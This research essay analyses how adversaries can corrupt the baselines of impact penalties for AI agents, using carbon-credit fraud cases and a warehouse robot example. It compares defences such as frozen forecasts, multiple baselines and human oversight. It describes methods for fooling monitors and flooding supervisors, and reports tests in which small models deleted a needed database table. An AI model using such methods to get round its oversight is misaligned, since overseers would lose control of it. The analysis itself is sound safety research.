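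Waste production at the first two projects jumped in the second quarter of 2011. At one plant, the rate of SF6 waste reached 16.9%, up from 2%, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015). The scheme counted a tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the rate is a share of production and the plant destroyed all the waste, every 100 tonnes of product would have earned about 404,000 credits instead of 48,000.

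Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, so growing sales cannot explain it. The increase began at all four plants exactly when extra waste started to earn extra credits. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud (The Daily Star, *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*).

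The two projects also changed their account of the past. In their original documents, they stated that the plants had already been destroying some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, which would reduce the credits they could claim. In 2011 they said this was inaccurate and that the plants had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version. Wherever a baseline depends on historical records, changing the records may be easier than changing what happens, just as forging a work schedule could be easier than rigging a shelf.

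The auditors who checked the later figures missed the problem, even though some reports showed more HFC-23 destroyed than produced. Researchers found it by comparing the plants' reports with historical data. The claimed reductions from the SF6 projects were 93 to 199 tonnes a year, but Russia had reported national emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began.

The same pattern appeared in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a parallel scheme for developing countries. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. After public concern about these plants, the UN revised its method for the scheme, and the European Union eventually banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions market.

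The overall damage in the parallel scheme is less clear. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports on an analysis of the scheme's 19 HFC-23 projects. Some had increased production during 2001 to 2004, the years that set their baselines, and received too many credits. Others received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. That would limit the harm to the climate, but each plant would still have had an incentive to raise its baseline, since it was paid according to its own baseline and not the average.

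### How close are these cases to a low-impact agent?

The electricity and carbon schemes paid for the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and an impact measure penalizes the same kind of difference. The mills exploited their baseline from their first day in the programme, and a few days of unusual behaviour affected payments for six months. Among the baselines used in impact measures, the starting-state baseline is the most similar to the mills' five-day baseline.

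Inaction baselines are usually predictions, not measurements of past behaviour, so running a generator slowly for a week would not affect them directly. However, a robot may have to learn from its idle days what happens when it does nothing. An adversary who mended crates on those days and left them broken on others could teach it that staying idle saves crates. This is a deduction, and the adversary might have to do this for much longer than five days.

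The Russian projects come closer to a predicted baseline, since their credits depended on what would have happened to gas that the plants themselves had produced. A robot would do the equivalent if it created a hazard and then collected a reward for removing it. Under the warehouse rule, the robot gets no credit for saving crates, so the penalty alone gives it no reason to do this. A task reward of 10 for every crate rescued from a crusher might give it a reason, if it lost less than 10 by putting the crate on the belt.

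The biggest difference is that the mills and chemical plants manipulated their own baselines and were paid according to them. An outsider who tampers with a robot's baseline receives nothing from the penalty and gains only from what the robot then does or fails to do. Even the consultancy that advised Rumford, which came closest to being an outsider, took a share of the payments. The cases are therefore better evidence that an agent or its operator would exploit a baseline than that an outsider would.

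None of these companies used a baseline to stop somebody else from working, so the cases provide no direct evidence about paralysis. We also can't tell from them how common manipulation is, because only the detected cases are on record. Investigators had meter readings, production figures and a lit-up stadium as evidence, but a threat that the adversary never has to carry out would leave much less.

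### Do current language-model agents use a baseline?

Many current AI agents are language models that use tools such as email, databases and code editors. If an agent does not calculate an impact penalty, there is no penalty baseline for an adversary to manipulate, but the adversary may still be able to influence what the agent regards as normal or safe.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mainly studied the side effects of these agents when evaluating models. Some evaluations let a model use simulated tools so that its mistakes do no damage, while others show it a record of risky behaviour and ask whether it recognizes the risk. Other systems use guards outside the model to block actions that are hard to reverse. None of these methods requires the model to compare the world with a baseline.

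A language model that saves a draft instead of sending an email is therefore probably following a learned habit or an instruction, and such habits can be inconsistent. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the researchers gave models tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. Earlier work traces this kind of guessing to training on next-word prediction, which teaches models to fill in missing details. These small models apparently defaulted to completing the action rather than doing nothing.

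*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does apply an explicit penalty to language-model agents, but separate overseers calculate it. These may be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer i gives a score q to every action a that the agent proposes, and to a conservative default a₀, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is

the sum, over all overseers, of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Overman and Bayati tested this on programming tasks with a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. The weaker overseers kept its violations close to the chosen target. The agent was the adversary in this test, and no outsider tampered with the default. The method doesn't require simulating what happens after the agent defers, so the baseline can be just an overseer's opinion of deferring. An outsider might change that opinion by planting a note that warns a server will fail unless somebody acts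 today.

After each step, the weight λ on the penalty changes by

η × (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target rate of losses and η sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5%, a full loss raises the weight by 0.95η and a step without loss lowers it by 0.05η, so the agent needs 19 clean steps to make up for one loss.

The guarantee on the long-run loss rate holds even if an adversary controls the sequence of events, but the adversary can still reduce how much the agent does. Suppose they cause a full loss after some share of the agent's actions and never when it defers. To keep losses at 5%, the agent can then act only on the following share of steps. (These figures are a deduction from the guarantee, not an experimental result.)

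| Share of actions followed by a staged loss | Share of steps on which the agent can act |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

If the adversary also causes losses when the agent defers, the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that enough caution will eventually prevent harm.

The insurance scheme also makes its comparison outside the language model. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, assigns a fixed default to each class of action. For example, the software records a proposed deletion without carrying it out, and holds a large refund until a person approves it. Chen tested three models on two database tasks, running each model five times on each task. When the risk budget was too small to cover the harmful action, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs.

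After the first refusal, the models proposed on average between 1.0 and 2.4 more actions that carried a toll, depending on the model and the task. When the budget was large enough to allow deleting a database table that was still needed, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in two. Chen did not test larger frontier models, which may behave differently. In these tests, though, the safe default came from the software around the models rather than the models themselves.

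Chen also simulated a refund desk and found that the simulation had to penalize wrongly refusing a legitimate refund, because otherwise the software scored best by blocking everything. No adversary had staged any harm. Counting only the damage done by acting was enough to make paralysis look perfectly safe.

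## Which defences help, and what does each give up?

A defence has to let the robot work when somebody has staged harm to stop it, and still penalize the robot in full when somebody has staged harm to excuse damage the robot does. Three of the earlier attacks can test whether a defence does both. The first two, the gate trap and the repair promise, paralyze the robot. The gate trap brings down four crates and makes a delivery worth −2. In the repair promise, a carpenter will mend five broken crates only if the robot stays idle. The third attack, the smashing promise, lets the robot crush the five crates in the short aisle without penalty because an adversary would smash them if the robot stayed idle.

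The verdicts below are again deductions from the published definitions.

### Settling the baseline in advance

An adversary cannot alter a baseline that the designers fixed before the adversary arrived. The simplest kind is a dated record, such as last month's inventory. The inventory lists the five crates in the short aisle as whole, so crushing them carries a penalty of 15 whatever anyone promises, and the robot takes the long route. The repair promise also fails if the inventory lists the carpenter's five crates as broken. But an old inventory is a starting-state baseline with an earlier date, so it brings back interference, and an adversary can again station the robot at a rigged shelf.

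A frozen forecast is better. The designers predict what will happen in the warehouse while the robot stays idle, including the forklift driver's rounds and the weekly disposal of old crates, and then keep that prediction fixed. The robot has no reason to obstruct any work in the forecast, but it still has a reason to prevent anything the forecast missed, including a shelf that somebody rigs later. Since the forecast misses more as it ages, the designers will want to update it, and each update gives an adversary another chance to get something they have staged into the baseline. An adversary could also do this by forging a work schedule.

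Chance events cause a separate problem, which Krakovna described on AXRP. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will walk in and eat the sushi. The agent should leave the dish if that person is coming, but destroying it is a side effect if nobody is. A forecast gives only the average of the two cases. In the warehouse, a forecast that gives a crate a 10% chance of breaking lowers the penalty for crushing it from 3 to 2.7, whether or not the crate would have broken. As a partial answer, Krakovna suggests comparing runs that share the same random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a simulation, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

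A robot can also learn its forecast. In the 2020 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agents sampled from what had happened after their own idle steps, and assumed that nothing would change in situations where they had never been idle. An adversary could corrupt the samples by behaving differently whenever the robot was idle. The fallback assumption would protect the crates from a promise to smash them, but it would also count other people's ordinary work against the robot.

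### A competent default

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. The warehouse robot's default could be the long route, which would restore the full penalty of 15 for crushing the five crates.

The adversary can respond by threatening to smash the crates if the robot takes the long route as well. If the threat is genuine, the owner loses the crates on either route, and a penalty of zero accurately describes the difference the robot makes. If the threat is a bluff, a robot that believed it would still compute a penalty of zero, which would be wrong.

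The gate trap exposes a different weakness. Both routes lead through the gate, so a robot on the long route would bring down the four crates too. Because the crates break on both branches, the penalty is zero, and the robot drives through and breaks them. The default prevents the paralysis only because it doesn't detect the wire. A more competent default would stop at the gate, leaving the crates whole in the baseline and the robot stuck at −2. Anyone who knows what the default fails to detect, or who helps to write or train it, can therefore use those failures to keep damage from being penalized.

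### What people expected

Designers could also compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done what people expected. For traffic, this gives much more sensible results than an inaction baseline. If the baseline is a world in which drivers suddenly stop steering, driving normally has an enormous impact. Measured against what people expect drivers to do, normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep at the wheel has a large one.

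The warehouse staff expect the robot to leave the crates alone, so the promise to smash them fails as long as it stays secret. But an adversary can easily change what the staff expect. They could put up a notice saying somebody will clear the short aisle on Friday, or smash a few crates every morning until the staff get used to it. Once the staff expect broken crates, the robot can break them without penalty.

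Expectations are also hard to measure. The designers would have to ask people, who may disagree with one another or hold conflicting expectations themselves. For example, someone can be surprised by a colleague's behaviour and still feel they should have seen it coming. This baseline is probably more useful for explaining what people mean by "impact" than for calculating it in a formula.

### The warehouse without the adversary

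The most direct defence against staging is to use as the baseline the warehouse as it would have been without the adversary. The five crates are then whole in the baseline, and crushing them carries a penalty of 15. Richens and colleagues provide a formal tool for this in *Counterfactual Harm*. It lets the person assessing whether an action was harmful specify which causal paths to count, and so exclude outcomes they do not regard as natural consequences of the action.

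The robot would have to know who the adversary is and what they have done. A saboteur could disguise a rigged shelf as a rotten one, or persuade the robot that honest work was part of a plot. If the robot believed this about last month's roof repairs, its baseline would contain a leaking roof and ruined stock, and the robot could ruin the same stock without penalty.

The gate trap remains in any case. Leaving the wire out of only the baseline branch has no effect, because the wire does nothing while the robot is idle. Leaving it out of both branches makes the delivery worth 10, so the robot opens the gate. The real wire is still there, so the four crates fall.

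### A real trap needs more than a new baseline

Four crates break when the robot opens the gate. If all four are whole in the baseline, the penalty is 12 and the robot won't make the delivery. The delivery becomes worthwhile only if at least one of those crates is already broken in the baseline, which lowers the penalty to 9 or less. But the robot could then crush that crate deliberately without penalty. Any baseline that allows the delivery therefore also permits some laundering.

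The repair promise is easier to defeat because it improves the baseline branch without changing the acting branch. A forecast frozen before the promise includes five broken crates and no carpenter, so the robot makes the delivery. Any new damage it causes still counts as impact. The owner loses the repairs, which may have been worth more than the delivery.

Lindner and colleagues also discuss Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities averaged over every outside disturbance, instead of two exact futures. This would weaken the trap with the steel ball on a ridge. If passing lorries shake the floor enough to send the ball either way, each stack has about the same chance of breaking whether or not the robot moves, and the penalty almost disappears. To keep the trap working, the adversary would have to shield the ridge from everything except the robot. Averaging doesn't help at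 the gate, where the wire pulls the shelf down every time. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of the averaging method.

### Several baselines at once

A robot could calculate its penalty under several baselines and combine the results. Suppose it uses the inaction baseline and a frozen forecast. If it crushes the five crates after the smashing promise, the penalty is 0 under the inaction baseline and 15 under the frozen forecast. If it makes a delivery after the repair promise, the penalties are 15 and 0.

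| Penalty used | After the smashing promise, the short route is worth | After the repair promise, a delivery is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The larger | −5, so the robot takes the long route | −5, so the robot stays idle |
| The smaller | 10, so the robot crushes the crates | 10, so the robot delivers |
| The average | 2.5, so the robot takes the long route | 2.5, so the robot delivers |

If the robot uses the larger of the two penalties, an adversary can paralyze it by corrupting either baseline. Richens and colleagues considered a similar rule, which takes the greatest harm over every possible default action, and found it undesirable in all their examples. If the robot uses the smaller penalty, corrupting either baseline is enough to excuse damage.

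Averaging makes each attack less effective but stops neither, and it passes both tests here only because the numbers are small. It raises the number of crates needed for the repair promise from four to seven. If a pallet blocks the long aisle, the robot will normally crush up to three crates to make a delivery, but after a smashing promise the average lets it crush six.

More baselines allow a finer balance between protection against paralysis and protection against laundering. Suppose the robot has m baselines and uses the kth largest penalty. If the untouched baselines agree, an adversary has to corrupt k baselines to inflate the penalty and m − k + 1 to deflate it. These two numbers add up to m + 1, so raising k strengthens protection against paralysis and weakens protection against laundering by the same amount. With three baselines and the middle penalty, the adversary needs to corrupt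 two for either attack.

The three standard baselines would be a poor choice for this. After the smashing promise, the starting-state baseline gives a penalty of 15 and both inaction baselines give 0, so the middle value is 0. After the repair promise, the penalties are 0, 15 and 15 in the same order, so the middle value is 15. One promise corrupts both inaction baselines because both depend on what happens while the robot is idle. The designers would need baselines that draw on separate information, such as an old inventory, an independent forecast and a supervisor's opinion.

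Designers could also switch baselines over time. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, so that the agent doesn't undo its own good work, but called the idea "a bit hacky". Someone who could make a task look complete, perhaps by scanning a parcel early, could choose when the reset happened.

### Changing what the penalty counts

If the penalty counted only losses to people, harmless changes could no longer paralyze the robot. Suppose a crate of glassware is worth 3 to its owner and an empty crate 0.1. To paralyze the robot, an adversary at the gate would then need more than a hundred empty crates, or four full ones that somebody would miss. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty ignores such values and depends only on the mass of waste. The plant may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over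 one that produces more waste that is all harmless, and adjusting the scale cannot correct this.

The smashing promise still works under this penalty, because the owner loses the glassware on the baseline branch too. The change does stop an adversary from using empty crates to excuse the loss of full ones. But designers give up the penalty on gains, which in some tests kept an agent from disabling its off switch. They also need to know what people value. In an example Krakovna discusses, an agent knocks a bucket into a swimming pool, and the damage depends on what was in the bucket. An adversary could corrupt this information by painting "vaccines" on empty crates.

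Turner's dilemma about other people's reactions suggests a compromise: capping the penalty for harm that passes through somebody else's free choice. With a cap of 6, a threat to smash five crates, or five hundred, lowers the value of a delivery only to 4, so the robot still delivers. But the robot could also order a worker to clear the short aisle with the crusher, and the penalty for that would also be at most 6. While the long route is open, the robot has no reason to give the order, since the long route is worth 9 and the order would leave it with 4. If the long route is blocked, the robot would give the order, because 4 is better than nothing.

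When the long route is open, any cap between 1 and 10 prevents both the paralysis and the delegated damage. When it is blocked, no cap prevents both, because a cap below 10 permits unlimited damage through other people and a cap above 10 lets threats stop the robot. This kind of cap also has no effect on the gate trap, where a wire does the damage, so an adversary facing a capped robot would use wires and timers instead of threats.

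Designers might instead limit how much any one person's losses can add to the penalty. With a limit of 2 each, an adversary needs at least five accomplices, or five invented customers, to raise the penalty to the value of a delivery. The limit is dangerous for anyone with a lot to lose, because the robot could destroy a customer's entire stock for a penalty of 2.

### Considerate agents among selfish people

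Some researchers have replaced impact on the world with effects on other people's prospects. In Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, an agent receives its task reward as usual, plus a bonus when it finishes:

bonus = γ × the sum, over all the other agents i, of αᵢ × (expected value of the final state to agent i)

The weights αᵢ are called caring coefficients. In one test, two agents needed the same key to finish a job.

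| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

A tiny weight saved the second agent 90 points in exchange for a loss of 1 point. Raising the weight above 1 moved 8 points from one agent to the other without changing the total of −58.

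This bonus does not use an inaction baseline, so the smashing promise fails. The owner values five broken crates less than five whole ones, so the agent earns less if it leaves the crates broken. The gate trap still works, because the owner is also worse off if four crates fall. The repair promise works too, but the robot stays idle because its idleness really would leave the owner better off.

The method assumes that the other agents will not exploit it. They follow fixed policies, so they neither learn nor bargain, and the agent receives a probability distribution over what they value. Alamdari and colleagues state that they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution. A selfish person would have good reason to distort it. In the key experiment, such a person would want a weight above 1, because that gains them 8 points at the first agent's expense.

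In another example, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. The agent walks around the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path. The agent multiplies the weight by the loss, so an owner who claimed to lose 200 could get the fence built with a weight of 1.

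A worst-case version is even easier to exploit. It counts only the possible set of values that makes the final state look worst, however unlikely, as long as its probability is above zero. Somebody could control the agent by persuading it that there was a one-in-a-million chance that any delivery would ruin a customer. Another version ignores improvements and penalizes only losses relative to the starting state, so the rigged-shelf attack would work again in a building where other people are also at work.

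*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes fairer ways of combining people's values, such as giving more weight to those who are worse off or holding a vote within each group. Giving more weight to the worse off rewards anyone who can convincingly pretend to be worse off. Voting limits how much people gain by exaggerating, but only if the agent can tell real voters from invented ones.

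### Asking a person

A robot that refers a blocked task to a person can get past the gate trap, because the person can have the wire cut. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. This works well against paralysis but does nothing against laundering, because laundering makes the penalty low. After the smashing promise, the robot's penalty is 0, so nothing prompts it to ask for feedback.

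A second rule could fix this by having the robot also ask whenever its baselines disagree, as they do when one gives 0 and another gives 15. Such disagreement is useful for deciding when to ask, even though it complicates calculating a single penalty.

An adversary can exploit the time it takes people to answer questions. Suppose a supervisor has two hours a day for questions and needs three minutes for each, which allows 40. The robot normally asks 10. If somebody rigs 90 fake wires that each prompt another question, the supervisor can answer only 40 of the 100, and on average six of the ten genuine questions go unanswered. If the robot treats no answer as a refusal, the adversary has paralyzed those tasks. If it treats no answer as permission, a dangerous request among the fakes can be approved without review. However, each fake wire is evidence of tampering, whereas a robot that stays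 silently in its dock gives nobody a reason to look behind the shelf.

Asking fewer, more informative questions would help. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which a system asks which features of its surroundings it may change, and chooses the questions from which it would learn the most. But permission to change a feature can outlast the situation that justified it. If the supervisor allows the robot to crush anything in the short aisle because the aisle holds only scrap, an adversary can put glassware there the next day.

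A robot could also learn to predict the answers and ask only when it is unsure. An adversary might then stage dozens of harmless cases, wait until the robot stops asking, and stage a harmful one that looks the same. Krakovna and colleagues think it is unclear how well an agent can learn about side effects from human oversight. They expect this to depend on the variety of situations people have supervised, and suggest that starting with an impact penalty could reduce the number of questions.

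*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a mathematical model of such an agent. At each step it faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who may be fallible. It never observes how well it did. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. The aim is for the agent to ask for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero.

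One version of the model includes an adversary who can choose each situation based on everything that has happened so far. A milder version limits how concentrated the situations can be. With the smoothness parameter σ set to 0.1, no group of situations can be more than ten times as likely as it would be if all situations were equally likely. The milder version doesn't cover a saboteur who can arrange one exact scene at will. The model also relies on transferring knowledge between similar situations, which can fail when a hidden wire makes a dangerous gate look like a safe one.

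### What the formal guarantees assume

Mathematical guarantees for agents with an impact term depend heavily on what their authors assume about the surroundings. Nayebi proves results about an agent that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, which cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The weights ensure that even the smallest impact outweighs the task:

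weight on impact > (2B ÷ c) × weight on the task

B is the largest absolute value the task score can take, and c is the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If B is 10 and c is 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. A penalty of 0.1 then subtracts more than 20, the full difference between the worst task score, −10, and the best, 10.

This protects very well against laundering, because Nayebi's do-nothing action leaves the world unchanged whatever an adversary has promised. But it also makes the robot much easier to paralyze. An adversary at the gate now needs only one crate instead of four, as long as its loss registers on any of the auxiliary goals.

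Because the penalty compares the future with the present, the robot is also penalized for changes that other people make during the same step, which gives it a mild reason to interfere. The penalty covers only one step ahead, so a crate that falls later can go unpenalized unless an auxiliary goal depends on the danger itself.

Paralysis is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent pursues its task as far as the four higher scores allow. The proof also assumes that the agent can find a truthful message with no impact. This assumption fails at the gate if every approved delivery brings down a crate.

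Nayebi's agent asks for approval before every action, which maximizes the supervisor's workload. The result that people benefit overall holds only if the supervisor is vigilant and switches the agent off whenever acting looks worse than stopping. In Nayebi's example, the supervisor approves everything, so if acting is worth −2 and shutdown −1, even a perfectly corrigible agent delivers −2.

Over many steps, the conditions become very demanding. They can all hold together only if the discount is below one third, unless the designers clip the rewards, so the agent must care very little about the future. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of steps, because Nayebi multiplies the agent's errors by

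1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

With a discount of 0.3 and ten steps, this sum is about 73,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

Nayebi assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, with the next state depending only on the present state and the action. A rigged gate fits this assumption, but a saboteur who studies the robot and changes tactics fits only if the state includes everything they have learned. The adversaries Nayebi discusses are hackers who rewrite the agent itself. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Such a check would not detect someone who moves crates around, because they leave the agent's code intact.

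Holtman (2019) proves in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that a safety layer keeps an agent open to correction in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. How an agent should degrade gracefully after a successful attack remains partly open.

### The defences compared

In the table, paralysis covers the gate trap and the repair promise, and laundering means the smashing promise.

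| Defence | Against paralysis | Against laundering | Who could corrupt it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecast | Stops the repair promise only | Stops it | Anyone who can alter records before the freeze | Accuracy over time; interference returns |
| Competent safe default | Frees the robot at the gate only by excusing the damage | Stops it unless the threat covers the default too | Whoever writes or trains the default | Expert time for every task |
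| What people expected | Fails at the gate | Stops it while the promise is secret | Anyone who can spread news or set a habit | A precise definition |
| World without the staging | Stops the repair promise only | Stops it | Anyone who can disguise staging or discredit honest work | Simplicity, since it must identify the adversary |
| Largest of several penalties | Makes paralysis easier | Stops it if one baseline is sound | Anyone who controls one baseline | Usefulness |
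| Smallest of several penalties | Stops the repair promise if one baseline is sound | Makes laundering easier | Anyone who controls one baseline | Safety |
| Counting only losses to people | Forces the adversary to risk things people value | Stops only the swap of cheap goods for valuable ones | Anyone who can misstate values | The penalty on gaining power |
| Cap on harm through others' choices | Stops threats but not wires | No effect | Anyone who can replace a person with a device | Protection from damage the agent delegates |
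| Limit on each person's losses | Requires more accomplices | No effect | Anyone who can invent people | Protection for people with much to lose |
| Rewards for others' welfare | Fails at the gate | Stops it | Anyone who exaggerates their losses | Independence from human values |
| Asking a person | Works while the person has time | Works only if disagreement between baselines prompts a question | Anyone who can flood or deceive the supervisor | Speed and attention |
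| Nayebi's ranked scores | One crate can be enough to stop the robot | Stops it | Anyone who can hack the agent or mislead the supervisor | Most tasks with any side effect |
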